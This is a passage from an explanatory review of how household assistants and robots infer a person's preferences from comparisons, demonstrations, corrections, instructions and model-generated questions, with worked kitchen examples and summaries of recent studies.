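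Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. In one task, a robot had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. The median correlation between the learned reward and the true one was 0.97 for the new method, 0.75 for a method that used random movements in random scenes, and 0.51 for one that worked from a single best guess. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant. In a delivery task, the correlations were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, and the new method did significantly better than both others. Participants also found the new method's questions easier to answer. But Tung and colleagues told them which preference to express, so the study measured how well six answers convey a clear preference. Real preferences about a kitchen may be less clear.

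Merker and colleagues start from a person's demonstrations and work out which features the person neglected. The robot keeps what it learned about the other features, treats the weights on the neglected ones as unknown, and asks about those. In simulation, this beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by up to 30.8%. In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, the better starting point improved the result, and so did a short explanation of what the robot was unsure about.

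The explanations also made the work feel easier, though one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of focusing answers on that feature peaked early and then declined, because those answers gave the robot no evidence about how to balance it against the rest.

### What a choice leaves out

If both kitchens have the toaster in the cupboard, the choice between them reveals nothing about where the person wants the toaster. In the Bradley-Terry model, the toaster's weight is multiplied by a difference of zero, so it doesn't affect the gap. A designer with a short list of features can make sure each one varies, but this is harder when a program generates the options. If an image generator always draws the cupboard doors shut, for example, the person can never show that they like them open.

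Options that differ in many ways cause the opposite problem, because the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. Collecting more choices doesn't always help. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes three simulated tasks in which the learned reward was still poor after 52,326 comparisons, because the system had given weight to features that were correlated with the ones that mattered. Pairs that differ in only one or two features avoid much of this confusion but require more questions. Asking for a brief reason can also help. With the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), someone can add "because it avoids collisions", and the system uses the reason to decide which difference explains the choice.

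A person may also miss a difference that they would care about. Two photos of a kitchen might look equally tidy even though one shows bleach within a toddler's reach. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that an even split of answers can mean either that two options are close in value or that the important difference is hard to see. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in value. The assistant also needs more answers when people pay less attention. In Xing's model, the number rises with the inverse square of attention, so half the attention requires four times as many answers.

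Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three kitchens, B is second and C is worst. B and C are identical except that C's counter is covered in post, so they are easy to compare. A has a completely different layout, which makes it harder to compare with either. Each pair comes up 100 times. A beats both B and C by 53 to 47, while B beats C by 62 to 38. A wins both of its contests, but it has 106 wins in total and B has 109. When every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B first.

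Xing found some evidence of such distortions in votes on pairs of chatbot answers, which contained more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would explain. In a separate set of visual comparisons, response times gave information about the size of the gap between the options that a single choice did not. An assistant could record response times without asking the person to do anything extra, although someone may also answer slowly because they are distracted.

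### Several explanations for the same choices

Even when a person's answers are perfect, several reward functions usually fit their choices, and we can't tell from the choices which one is right. This is called partial identifiability.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, choice probabilities depend only on the gaps between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility leaves those gaps unchanged, so the choices can't show whether the person likes both kitchens or dislikes both. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that the utilities of two options can be compared only if a chain of comparisons links them. If someone has compared kitchens with kitchens and sofas with sofas, the assistant doesn't know whether they would rather it spent the afternoon on the kitchen or the living room. Features can link the two groups, but only if they matter in the same way in both rooms. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning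 For Economics* (2026) notes that a learned reward can produce useful behaviour without soundly measuring how well off people are.

In the earlier kitchen example, where the weights add up to one, someone who prefers the cupboard layout (0.9 for clear counters, 0.3 for easy reach) to the open one could have any weight on clear counters above 0.5. If they always choose the layout they value more, repeating the question won't narrow that range. Now suppose the assistant could also hide everything, including the kettle, for scores of 0.95 and 0. This bare kitchen is better than the cupboard layout if the weight on clear counters is above about 0.86 and worse if it is below, so the assistant can't tell from the earlier choice which of the two the person would prefer.

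Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods pick one reward function that fits and then act as if it were the true one. An assistant that picked a weight of 0.9 would hide the kettle. They propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. If the true weight is 1, the cupboard layout is 0.05 worse than the bare kitchen. If it is just above 0.5, the bare kitchen is almost 0.125 worse. Their rule therefore chooses the cupboard layout, which has the smaller worst loss.

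The assistant also knows from that maximum loss of 0.05 how much worse its ignorance could make the outcome, which it couldn't learn from a single best guess. But this rule gives an unlikely weight as much influence as a likely one. If the assistant has good reason to think that nearly everyone like this person has a weight close to 0.95, an average over the probable weights would serve the person better.

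### Comparing unfinished results

If a person sees only finished kitchens, one choice has to cover every design decision. An assistant can also stop partway and ask which half-finished version looks more promising. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) does this with image generation. Its program writes descriptions in six steps, starting with the subject and then adding details such as style and lighting. After each step, the user sees images made from four partial descriptions and picks the best. The probability of choosing an option is exp(u) for that option divided by the sum of exp(u) over all four, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options.

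The method uses optimal design to choose which descriptions to show. In the main test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini simulated users by choosing images to match one of ten assigned styles, such as "cyberpunk" or "watercolor". After 50 rounds of six choices each, the learned preferences predicted 60.4% of held-out choices, compared with 51.1% when the descriptions were picked at random and 25% for guessing. But the designed questions did worse than random ones on three styles, including "forest", where they trailed by 22.8 percentage points. Only one person took part in the human study, and Schacht and colleagues report only example images from it. The method looks promising for visual taste, but it's too early to say how well it would work with people or in homes.

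Partial comparisons give several answers per attempt and help show which step made the difference. They can also catch a mistake before the assistant builds on it. For example, a user who dislikes how the assistant is sorting the first of six cupboards can say so before it starts on the others. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studied computer agents doing tasks with several steps and found that checking partway saved a lot of time when the agent made an error early, but took slightly longer when the error came late.

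The main risk is that people judge an unfinished job by how they expect it to end. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first is better if only what happens in the clip counts, but most people would choose the second. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people imagine how a partial result will continue before judging it.

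Suppose a person is choosing between two versions of an unfinished kitchen cleanup. In version A, the assistant has put away the mugs, which the person values at 3, but has filled the sink with pans. The person doubts that it will deal with the pans, so they expect the rest of the job to add only 1. In version B, the assistant has put away only the plates, which the person values at 2, but they expect the rest to add 4. They choose B because they expect it to total 6, compared with 4 for A. An assistant that counted only the finished work would wrongly conclude that they care more about plates than mugs.

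Knox and colleagues suggest scoring each clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. In a simple grid world, this predicted people's choices better than adding up the rewards in each clip. Marklund and Van Roy (*Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, 2024) object that this method works only if the person's expectations are right. If the assistant knows that it will clear the sink and wrongly assumes that the person knows this too, it will misread the choice of B. They propose adding the value of what has already happened to the person's own estimate of what comes next, and learning both from the choices. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers the person's goals even when the person's expectations are wrong.

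One of those assumptions is that the person imagines the future the same way throughout. At home, their expectations will change as they watch the assistant work. As with other vague options, it may be simpler to put the missing detail into the question ("the pans go in the dishwasher"). Pictures of partial results carry a similar risk, because an image generator has to fill in everything the description leaves out, and a person may choose an image for something the description never mentioned.

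### From video clips to chatbots

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to two research groups that independently introduced it in 2011. It became widely known in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs from people's choices between pairs of short clips, including clips of a simulated robot attempting a backflip. Their method assumed that only the rewards within each clip mattered, an assumption that Knox and colleagues later challenged. After the 2017 work, researchers applied the approach to language models, training a reward model on people's choices between answers and using it to improve those models. In 2023, direct preference optimisation let researchers train a language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Others have used comparisons for robots and image generators.

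Chatbot developers can collect answers from large numbers of people, but a household assistant has to learn from one person or a few. Studies with robots often use more comparisons than a household would tolerate. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each made 50 comparisons for a simulated robot that pressed a button and another 50 for one that opened a door. At ten seconds per comparison, one person would need about 83 minutes to make all 500 comparisons for a single task.

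### When comparisons are worth the time

Comparisons suit preferences that a person can recognise more easily than describe, such as how close a robot may pass with a hot drink, how a shelf should look, or whether to fold the laundry quickly or neatly, a trade-off that Tung and colleagues mention. Comparisons work best when a picture or clip shows the relevant difference, a few features cover most of what matters, and the assistant will use the answers many times. Six to ten well-chosen questions may then be enough.

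Comparisons also require little physical effort. Merker and colleagues' participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8, while a separate group who had guided a robot's arm by hand rated that task at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. But *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) argues that even carefully selected comparisons demand too much of people with paralysis who use assistive robots.

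Comparisons are too slow for many household preferences. Someone who wants the mugs beside the kettle can say so in a few words, while an assistant that asked them to choose between pictures might need several rounds to find out. It is also quicker to state an unusual rule, such as never moving one particular vase, which may not correspond to any feature the assistant varies. If the person wants the kitchen tidied just once, before guests arrive, answering ten questions could take longer than moving a few things afterwards.

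## Learning from demonstrations and example placements

When people put away their own shopping, they show an assistant where several things go without answering any questions. This takes no extra effort, because they would have done the work anyway. An assistant can learn from a whole demonstration, from one object the person has placed, or from a correction, when the person changes something the assistant did.

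### From an action to an aim

Suppose someone takes a mug out of the dishwasher and puts it in the top-left cupboard. The assistant considers three rules the person might be following: mugs go in that cupboard, things for hot drinks go there, or anything goes in the nearest free space. It starts by giving each rule a probability of 1/3.

People usually, but not always, act in ways that serve their aims, so the assistant estimates how likely this placement would be under each rule. Someone following the mug rule or the hot-drinks rule would use the top-left cupboard with probability 0.9. Someone using the nearest free space would choose it with probability 0.3, because other spaces are about as near. The assistant multiplies and rescales as in the earlier toaster example, which gives probabilities of 3/7 each for the mug and hot-drinks rules and 1/7 for the nearest-space rule.

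The person probably chose that cupboard for a reason, but the assistant can't tell whether the cupboard is for mugs or for hot-drink items in general. Watching ten more mugs go in wouldn't help, because both rules predict each mug equally well. Seeing where a teapot goes would help. The hot-drinks rule again gives the top-left cupboard a probability of 0.9, but the mug rule doesn't cover teapots, so if the kitchen has five places for one, it gives each place 0.2. The nearest-space rule gives the top-left cupboard 0.3, as before.

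| Rule | At the start | After the mug | If the teapot goes in the same cupboard | If the teapot goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs go there | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Hot-drink things go there | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Nearest free space | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

An assistant with limited time should therefore watch where the person puts objects for which the likely rules predict different places. For example, it could test the nearest-space rule by watching what the person does with a mug at the far end of the kitchen.

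The probability of 0.9 comes from an assumption about how consistent people are. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a common model that treats people as "noisily optimal":

P(action, given an aim) = exp(β × value of the action) / (sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions)

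This is the Bradley-Terry model with every possible action as an option and an added number, β, for the person's consistency. Suppose the mug could go in five places, where the right one is worth 1 and the others 0. With β at 0, the person chooses at random and uses the right place with probability 0.2. The probability rises to 0.40 with β at 1 and to 0.9 with β at about 3.6.

### From weights to written rules

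Robotics researchers use the term inverse reinforcement learning when a system learns the weights on its features from behaviour. The assistant's features then determine what it can do with a new object. Newman tested this in a simulation of arranging household objects. One version learned a separate score for each object in each location, and another learned scores for qualities such as material and shape. The version that used qualities could place objects it had never seen, as long as the simulated person's preferences followed those qualities. When the preferences followed no such pattern, separate scores worked better.

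Language models made it possible to write the rule in words instead. TidyBot, which Wu, Antonova and colleagues presented in 2023, gave a language model a few written examples of where a person puts things. The model summarised them as general sorting rules, which a robot could apply to other objects. But a single written rule can hide uncertainty. If the model has only one mug as an example and writes "mugs go in the top-left cupboard", it leaves out the hot-drinks rule, which fits just as well. It would be safer to have the model write several rules and use the calculation above to give each one a probability.

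Newman also tested how well models could generalise from real people's examples. In an online study, 199 people made 995 table settings by dragging items onto a table from a set of 125 pictures of plates, cups and cutlery. The models had to predict an unseen setting from others by the same person. The main score measured how closely the predicted layout matched the real one, ignoring any shift or rotation of the whole setting.

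At a medium level of strictness, the best of the main methods produced a close enough layout 48% of the time, and other people who saw four of the person's settings did so 43% of the time. Copying one of the person's earlier settings worked 59% of the time, but this method had perfect information about where each object was. People who repaired their own setting after the program had disturbed it came close enough 79% of the time.

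These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, an assistant that sets the same table every evening should probably start by copying the example placements, and use its theories about the user's preferences only for new objects. Choosing the objects was harder than arranging them. One method picked exactly the right object about 4% of the time with no examples and 9% with two, and four examples did no better than two.

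A rule about where things go also has no option for objects that don't belong anywhere in the room. APOLLO, the system in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, can leave an object unplaced. It trains a small model on five earlier arrangements by one person in one setting. For each object, the model assigns a probability to every surface and to leaving the object unplaced. If the top two probabilities are nearly tied, APOLLO passes the decision to a large language model.

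Its developers used two collections of arrangements. The first already existed and covers 72 users, each arranging objects on a single piece of furniture. Every object in that collection has a place. For the second, a language model generated 30 fictional users with habits such as keeping everything within low reach, and arranged 900 scenes as those users would. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

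| | Existing collection | Invented users, all decisions | Invented users, where to place | Invented users, when to leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Small model alone | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Language model alone | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

On the existing collection, a version of TidyBot scored 0.44, but it worked from one randomly chosen arrangement while APOLLO had five. APRICOT, which normally asks questions, scored 0.53 without asking any. APOLLO is only slightly better than its own small model. Its main benefit is that it uses the language model less, sending it only 23% of the objects in the existing collection.

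The results for invented users show that knowing where things go and knowing what to leave alone are different skills. They don't show how well APOLLO would suit a real household, because no new participants took part and the invented users only reflect a language model's idea of a person. The language models were also older: GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

### One person's rules in another person's home

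In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) found that an assistant would often go wrong if, to save time, it applied what it learned from one person to the next. They interviewed five older adults about 74 to 85 household tasks each, 173 distinct tasks in all. For each task, the person said whether a robot should do it now, do it later, remind them or take no action. The average agreement between two people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

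Participants disagreed about mixing cake batter, for example, because one trusted the robot to follow a recipe, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it themselves. Even these five people would have needed robots that behaved very differently, but they were responding to imagined scenes, and five is too few to estimate how much older adults in general disagree.

Asking people to write out all their rules wouldn't be practical. Patel and Chernova estimate that the preferences they collected would take 76.5 rules for every 100 scenarios. Their system, TAACo, describes each task by broad qualities, such as whether it is noisy, mundane or something a person might be particular about. GPT-4 scores how well each quality fits the task, and a smaller model learns from one person's answers which qualities matter to them.

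With 40 answers from a person, TAACo predicted the right response for 71% of new tasks. This was 16% better, in relative terms, than GPT-4 with the same answers, and 54% better than a system of explicit rules. Accuracy fell to 64% when the researchers didn't train the model on people's reasons for their answers, and rose to 89% when they corrected GPT-4's scores to match those reasons. Some of GPT-4's scores were plainly wrong, such as one indicating that a pot involves an open flame. Newer models should make fewer mistakes like that, but no model can predict without evidence whether a particular person cares about cake batter.

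In *PARAssist*, Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) infer similar preferences from what people do. Their robot watches which tasks a person does alone and which they hand over. A vision-language model rates each task on 15 demands, such as overhead reaching, bending and memory. The robot uses these ratings to learn which demands make the person more likely to want help. If the person later says "help me with the laundry", the robot lists possible tasks and scores each one by multiplying its relevance to what the person has been doing by how likely they are to want help with it.

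The main test used videos of a user in three laundry scenarios, with ten trials of each. In the first scenario, the user had handed over tasks that involved reaching high, so a good suggestion was to fetch a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. The user had handed over bending in the second and heavy lifting in the third. At least one of the robot's top two suggestions both matched the pattern and helped start the washer in 9 of the reaching trials and all of the bending and lifting trials. Without the preference score, neither suggestion matched the pattern in 7 of the reaching trials and 6 of the lifting trials.

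These results are good, but the test was narrow. The research team judged the suggestions, and its members also acted out a second test with a university receptionist. Aliasghari and Nejat leave studies with independent users to future work. The model took about a minute on average to produce suggestions. With less reasoning, it took 20 to 24 seconds but did worse in two of the three scenarios.

### More goals than anyone could list

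The mug example has three possible rules, but an assistant may face far more possible goals than it could check. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint, so the assistant has to infer the house from what the person builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier work on such problems had used fewer than 20 goals.

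The assistant predicts the block at each position separately instead of assigning a probability to each possible house. A neural network estimates how likely each of ten block types is at each of the building area's 1,100 positions, which takes only 11,000 numbers. The network also predicts what the person will do next. A planning program then looks ahead through possible actions by both partners and picks the assistant's next move. Predicting each block separately loses information about which blocks go together. If the walls will be either all brick or all wood, the predictions can show only that each block has an even chance of being brick. An assistant that predicted each object's place in a kitchen separately would also miss which objects belong together.

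In simulation, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and saved about four actions. Sixteen real people then each built one house under several conditions. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. The imitating assistant scored 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0.

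Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared simulated people for training the assistant. Two of these pursued their goal almost perfectly or with a little randomness, much as the noisily optimal model assumes. They finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%, and assistants trained with them did worst. The most useful simulated people combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people. The noisily optimal model evidently describes human building poorly, and I see no reason to expect it to describe tidying much better.

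The method is promising for large goal spaces, but the blueprint made the problem easier than tidying a home. Every block was either right or wrong, and participants always knew exactly what they wanted.

### When behaviour misleads

A placement doesn't always reflect a preference. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had just tidied a set of objects. One described placing small things "without thinking, just putting it down". An assistant that treated each of these placements as a preference would learn rules the person never had. Habit was one of the four considerations in the layout study by Fashae and colleagues, so it can be part of what someone wants. But people also keep habits they would happily drop if offered a better arrangement.

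Constraints cause similar mistakes when the assistant doesn't know about them. Suppose someone leaves a mug on the counter because the cupboard is full, and the assistant is deciding whether the rule is that mugs go in the cupboard or that they stay on the counter. If it thinks the cupboard had space, the placement is 36 times as likely under the counter rule as under the cupboard rule (0.9 against 0.025). If it knows the cupboard was full, the four remaining places are equally likely under the cupboard rule, so the ratio falls to 3.6 (0.9 against 0.25) and the placement is much weaker evidence for the counter rule.

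Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, give their planning program feedback about both physical limits and preferences. The program can learn that a placement failed because a container was shut, and can learn from adjustments people make in daily life, including unconscious ones. Feedback about physical limits helps with limits on the robot, but limits on the person are harder to detect. For example, someone with a sore shoulder may keep everything on low shelves for a month, but want to use the high ones again afterwards. PARAssist partly allows for such changes by training only on data from the past seven days.

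Some errors occur because the assistant's model lacks a relevant feature. One person in Patel and Chernova's interviews was happy for the robot to pour oil into a pan on the stove but never wanted it to turn the stove on. TAACo lists the objects in each task but not the role each one plays, so it had trouble telling these cases apart. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot's model has no feature for distance from the table, the robot will attribute the push to something else.

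An assistant can sometimes notice this problem by checking how well its best explanation fits. Suppose a person sorts their crockery by colour, which isn't among the assistant's features, and the assistant starts out thinking two other rules are equally likely. After five placements, one rule has predicted two correctly and the other has predicted one. If the assistant assumes that people follow their rule 90% of the time, it will be 97% sure of the better rule, even though that rule got three of the five placements wrong.

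Bobu and colleagues address this by learning β along with the aim. In this example, the assistant could also consider the possibility that its rules don't explain the person's choices, with each of five places equally likely. If it starts with even odds between "consistent" and "random", it ends up 98% sure of "random". Its confidence in the better rule drops from 97% to 51%, so it has learned almost nothing about which rule is right, which is correct because both are wrong. It should then change its behaviour very little and find out what it is missing, perhaps by asking why the blue mug went on the shelf.

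Low confidence doesn't identify the missing feature, and a careless person's actions also produce it. High confidence can be misplaced too, because, as Bobu and colleagues point out, a robot may explain an action fairly well with the features it has and mistake the rest for noise. This becomes more likely as the model grows more flexible, since it can then fit almost anything. More varied examples would help, because a wrong explanation that fits five placements is less likely to fit fifty. Bobu and colleagues' experiments covered robot arm movements with only a few features, so the method still needs testing on something as varied as a kitchen.

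### When to watch, accept corrections or ask

Watching a person works best when they are doing the chore anyway and the assistant can see what alternatives they had. It also suits preferences that are hard to put into words, such as how far apart to set the plates. But it can be a poor choice for the people who need help most. Aliasghari and Nejat note that demonstrating a task can be difficult for older adults with limited mobility.

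Corrections are often better than questions when a mistake is easy to undo. Moving one mug takes a few seconds and shows the assistant both where the mug should go and where it shouldn't. Newman's program for loading a simulated dishwasher lowers the score of the place the robot chose and raises the score of the place the person moved the object to. The program started from patterns in 1,000 simulated people's preferences. Before it had learned anything about a new simulated person, it placed 77% of objects correctly with five objects and five locations, but only 41% with 25 of each. It did better than the alternatives immediately after the simulated person's preferences changed without warning.

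Physically pushing a robot is also a natural way to show it how close to the table to carry a cup. But a person can't give a reason with a push, as they can when correcting a bag-packing robot aloud. An assistant shouldn't wait for a correction when its first mistake could break an heirloom or start a fire.

A system can also combine watching people with asking them questions. Hu and colleagues had 18 people wear smart glasses while they tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory arranged like a home. In one round, participants decided what to teach the robot. In another, the system asked questions after they finished, and in a third it asked during the task. The system chose questions by multiplying a score for relevance to the current activity by a score for usefulness in later chores.

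Overall workload was about the same in all three rounds, but the source of the effort changed. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at 4.7 when they led the teaching, and below 3 when the robot asked questions. They rated the effort of reconstructing what they had been doing at 5.3 when the questions came after the task, and 3.6 when they came during it. Questions during the task seemed to interrupt them more, although the evidence for this was weak. Eleven participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to lead the teaching.

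The participants were 19 to 33 years old and had to imagine that the objects were theirs. The study measured how teaching the robot felt, and didn't test whether the robot gave better help afterwards. It does suggest a sensible way to combine the two methods. The assistant could watch first and then, while the person is still holding the object, ask about the one thing the action left unclear. In the mug example, it could ask whether the teapot goes there too.

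## Learning from instructions, feedback and open questions

An assistant that sees someone put a mug beside the kettle has to guess why. If the person says "keep the hot-drink things together", they have named the feature that matters. That instruction also applies to the teapot, the coffee grinder and anything they buy later, unlike a single placement or a choice between two pictures.

The sentence is still easy to misinterpret. Milk goes in tea and coffee, but people don't want it kept beside the kettle, and "together" could mean on the same shelf or in the same half of the kitchen. People leave such details out because another person would fill them in.

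### Requests that also describe tastes

A customer who tells a travel agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight" picks out one flight and also hints that they like the airline. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learns from both. Earlier approaches identified the flight the customer meant and learned only from that flight. If it was the most expensive one, they might infer that the customer likes paying more.

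The program assumes that people choose their words partly to point out the option they want now, and partly to describe what they like in general:

P(words, given tastes) = α × P(words, if only pointing out the best option) + (1 − α) × P(words, if only describing the tastes)

The number α sets the balance between the two, and Lin and colleagues used 0.5. Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the only one without stops, and another airline is cheaper. The assistant initially treats it as equally likely that the customer mostly cares about JetBlue, avoiding stops or a low price. "The JetBlue flight" and "the nonstop flight" identify the same flight equally well, so each has a probability of 0.5 of being chosen to identify it. The other numbers are invented.

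| What the customer mostly cares about | Says "JetBlue" to point out the flight | Says "JetBlue" to describe their tastes | Average | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| No stops | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Low price | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the assistant had learned only from which flight the customer asked for, it would have given a preference for JetBlue and a preference for no stops a probability of 0.5 each. If it had used only the customer's description, it would have given low price and no stops equal probability, even though a customer who wanted the cheapest flight would have asked for a different one. The same reasoning applies when someone asks for "the blue mug" and the blue mug is also the biggest.

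To test the program, Lin and colleagues had pairs of online workers play a flight-booking game. One worker in each pair received random flight preferences and had to help the other book the right flights. The program learned from the messages in the 91 games where the pairs had communicated best, then chose among three new flights at a time. It picked the right flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% using only the descriptive part of the formula, 52.8% using only the pointing part, and 33% expected from guessing.

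So most of the benefit came from treating the words as a description. This helped most when the program had seen only a few messages. Later, the flights added more, because people kept mentioning the same few strong likes while each new flight gave some evidence about every feature. A household assistant might likewise rely heavily on what a new user says and pay more attention over time to what they pick.

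The workers were describing tastes assigned to them, so they were probably more explicit than people describing their own tastes would be. Even so, some of their messages were ambiguous. Someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like the airline, or may only be using its name to identify the flight.

### How a clear sentence can mislead

People use the same words differently. In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that looks for a particular object, such as a cabinet, by asking yes-or-no questions. In 134 searches, it ruled out the right object. In about a quarter of these, two AI models given the same picture answered the robot's question differently. Such answers can depend on what someone counts as "light brown".

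People also state rules that they don't fully hold. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". The participant had probably listed the endings that came to mind. An assistant that treated that list as complete would have rejected an address the person was happy with.

A rule may apply only in some situations, even when someone means it exactly as they said it. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge the use of personal information, gives the example of someone who only goes to concerts by original artists, never tribute acts. When the person later asks about a restaurant for their parents' anniversary, an assistant recommends the "original" branch and cites the concert rule. In another example, a woman once mentioned that she prefers female practitioners "if possible".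 An assistant that treats this as decisive in an urgent search for a dermatologist has its facts right but gives a mild preference far too much weight.

One remark can also mix lasting preferences with temporary instructions. In a kitchen, someone might say "less salt, and serve mine first, I'm late". The assistant should remember the preference for less salt but apply the rest only to that meal. *Learning What to Keep* (2026) simulates this kind of feedback by combining general corrections about style or length with points that matter only for the current request.

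It would help to record who each preference concerns, when it applies and how strict it is. Hu and colleagues' smart-glasses system already stores the first two with each statement. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has the assistant then choose whether to apply or suppress each stored preference, depending on things like the task and who the result is for. For example, a cook's love of chilli shouldn't affect what the assistant makes for a visiting toddler.

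A developer has to test whether an assistant fails to apply a preference and whether it applies one where it doesn't belong. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) recommends questions that don't mention the preference but that an ordinary answer would probably get wrong. If someone avoids dairy, "make a white sauce" is therefore a better test than "make a dairy-free sauce". A request to make the same sauce for a guest who loves butter would test whether the assistant can set the preference aside.

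### Letting a language model ask the questions

People often leave things out because they don't know what the assistant needs. One participant in Hu and colleagues' study didn't realise they needed to tell the robot that they used their laptop for work and study at home until it asked. Another hadn't thought to explain which cups they used for which drinks.

Li and colleagues, in work presented at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, had a language model ask the questions. It writes them one at a time, taking earlier answers into account, and a language model then uses the whole conversation to predict what the person would want in new cases. They call this generative active task elicitation (GATE), and compare it with three older ways of specifying a task:

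| | Passive: the person gives the information without follow-up questions | Interactive: the system chooses what to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| By example | Supervised learning: the person labels a set of examples | Active learning: the system picks informative examples from a fixed collection |
| Free-form | Prompting: the person writes a description | GATE: a language model writes the questions |

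Li and colleagues tried three types of GATE question. For a kitchen, an open question might be "What do you like to have within reach when you cook?", and a yes-or-no question might be "Do you like to keep the counters clear?" In the third type, the model makes up an example, such as a kitchen with the toaster put away and the kettle left out, and asks whether the person would accept it.

The experiment had 388 participants, each of whom used one method on one task for up to five minutes and then judged a set of test cases. Depending on the task, they said whether they would like to read each of 16 articles, whether stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 strings looked like a well-formed email address. GPT-4 wrote the questions and predicted the participants' judgments. Li and colleagues tested supervised and active learning only on the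 article task, because the other tasks had no ready-made collection of examples.

For each test case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much this score improved after each minute of conversation and added up the improvements, so methods that drew out useful information early did better.

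Open questions did significantly better than all three older methods on the articles, and better than written descriptions on the email addresses. On the moral task they did about as well as written descriptions.

The email result is less impressive than it sounds, because the written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. Only the made-up examples gave a significant improvement over no information on that task, while open questions and yes-or-no questions didn't. The task also measured what people believed about email addresses more than what they wanted. The article task is a closer match for a kitchen, since people's tastes differ and nobody has a full list of what matters to them.

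Part of GATE's advantage was speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the predictions made after the full five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but not always significantly. An assistant in long-term use would benefit less from learning faster at the start.

GATE was also no more tiring than writing a description, and usually less tiring, especially when participants only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions. People who wrote descriptions tended to overestimate how much they had covered. On the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

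The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and current models are far more capable. The ranking of methods may depend on the model. When Li and colleagues gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, open questions still beat the older methods on articles but fell behind on email addresses. They suggest that careless answers misled GPT-4o more easily. In their example, someone said "no" when asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". But the person may have meant only that a full stop wasn't required, in which case the question was ambiguous and the answers were consistent.

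A model that asks open questions can also get stuck on one subject. Mixtral, another model in the study, learned that a participant liked post-apocalyptic fiction and kept asking about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model asked about running as preparation for real emergencies.

### Whether the questions changed people's preferences

An assistant that asks "wouldn't you like clearer counters?" may create the preference it then records. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing participants who answered GATE's questions with those who wrote descriptions. They plotted the share of each group that said yes to each test case, found that the shares were generally close, and concluded that the questions had not shifted people's preferences.

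This comparison can't rule out that individuals changed their minds. If six people out of 30 switch from yes to no and another six switch from no to yes, 40% have changed their answers but the share saying yes is the same. The two groups contained different people, so the study has no earlier answers to compare with anyone's later ones.

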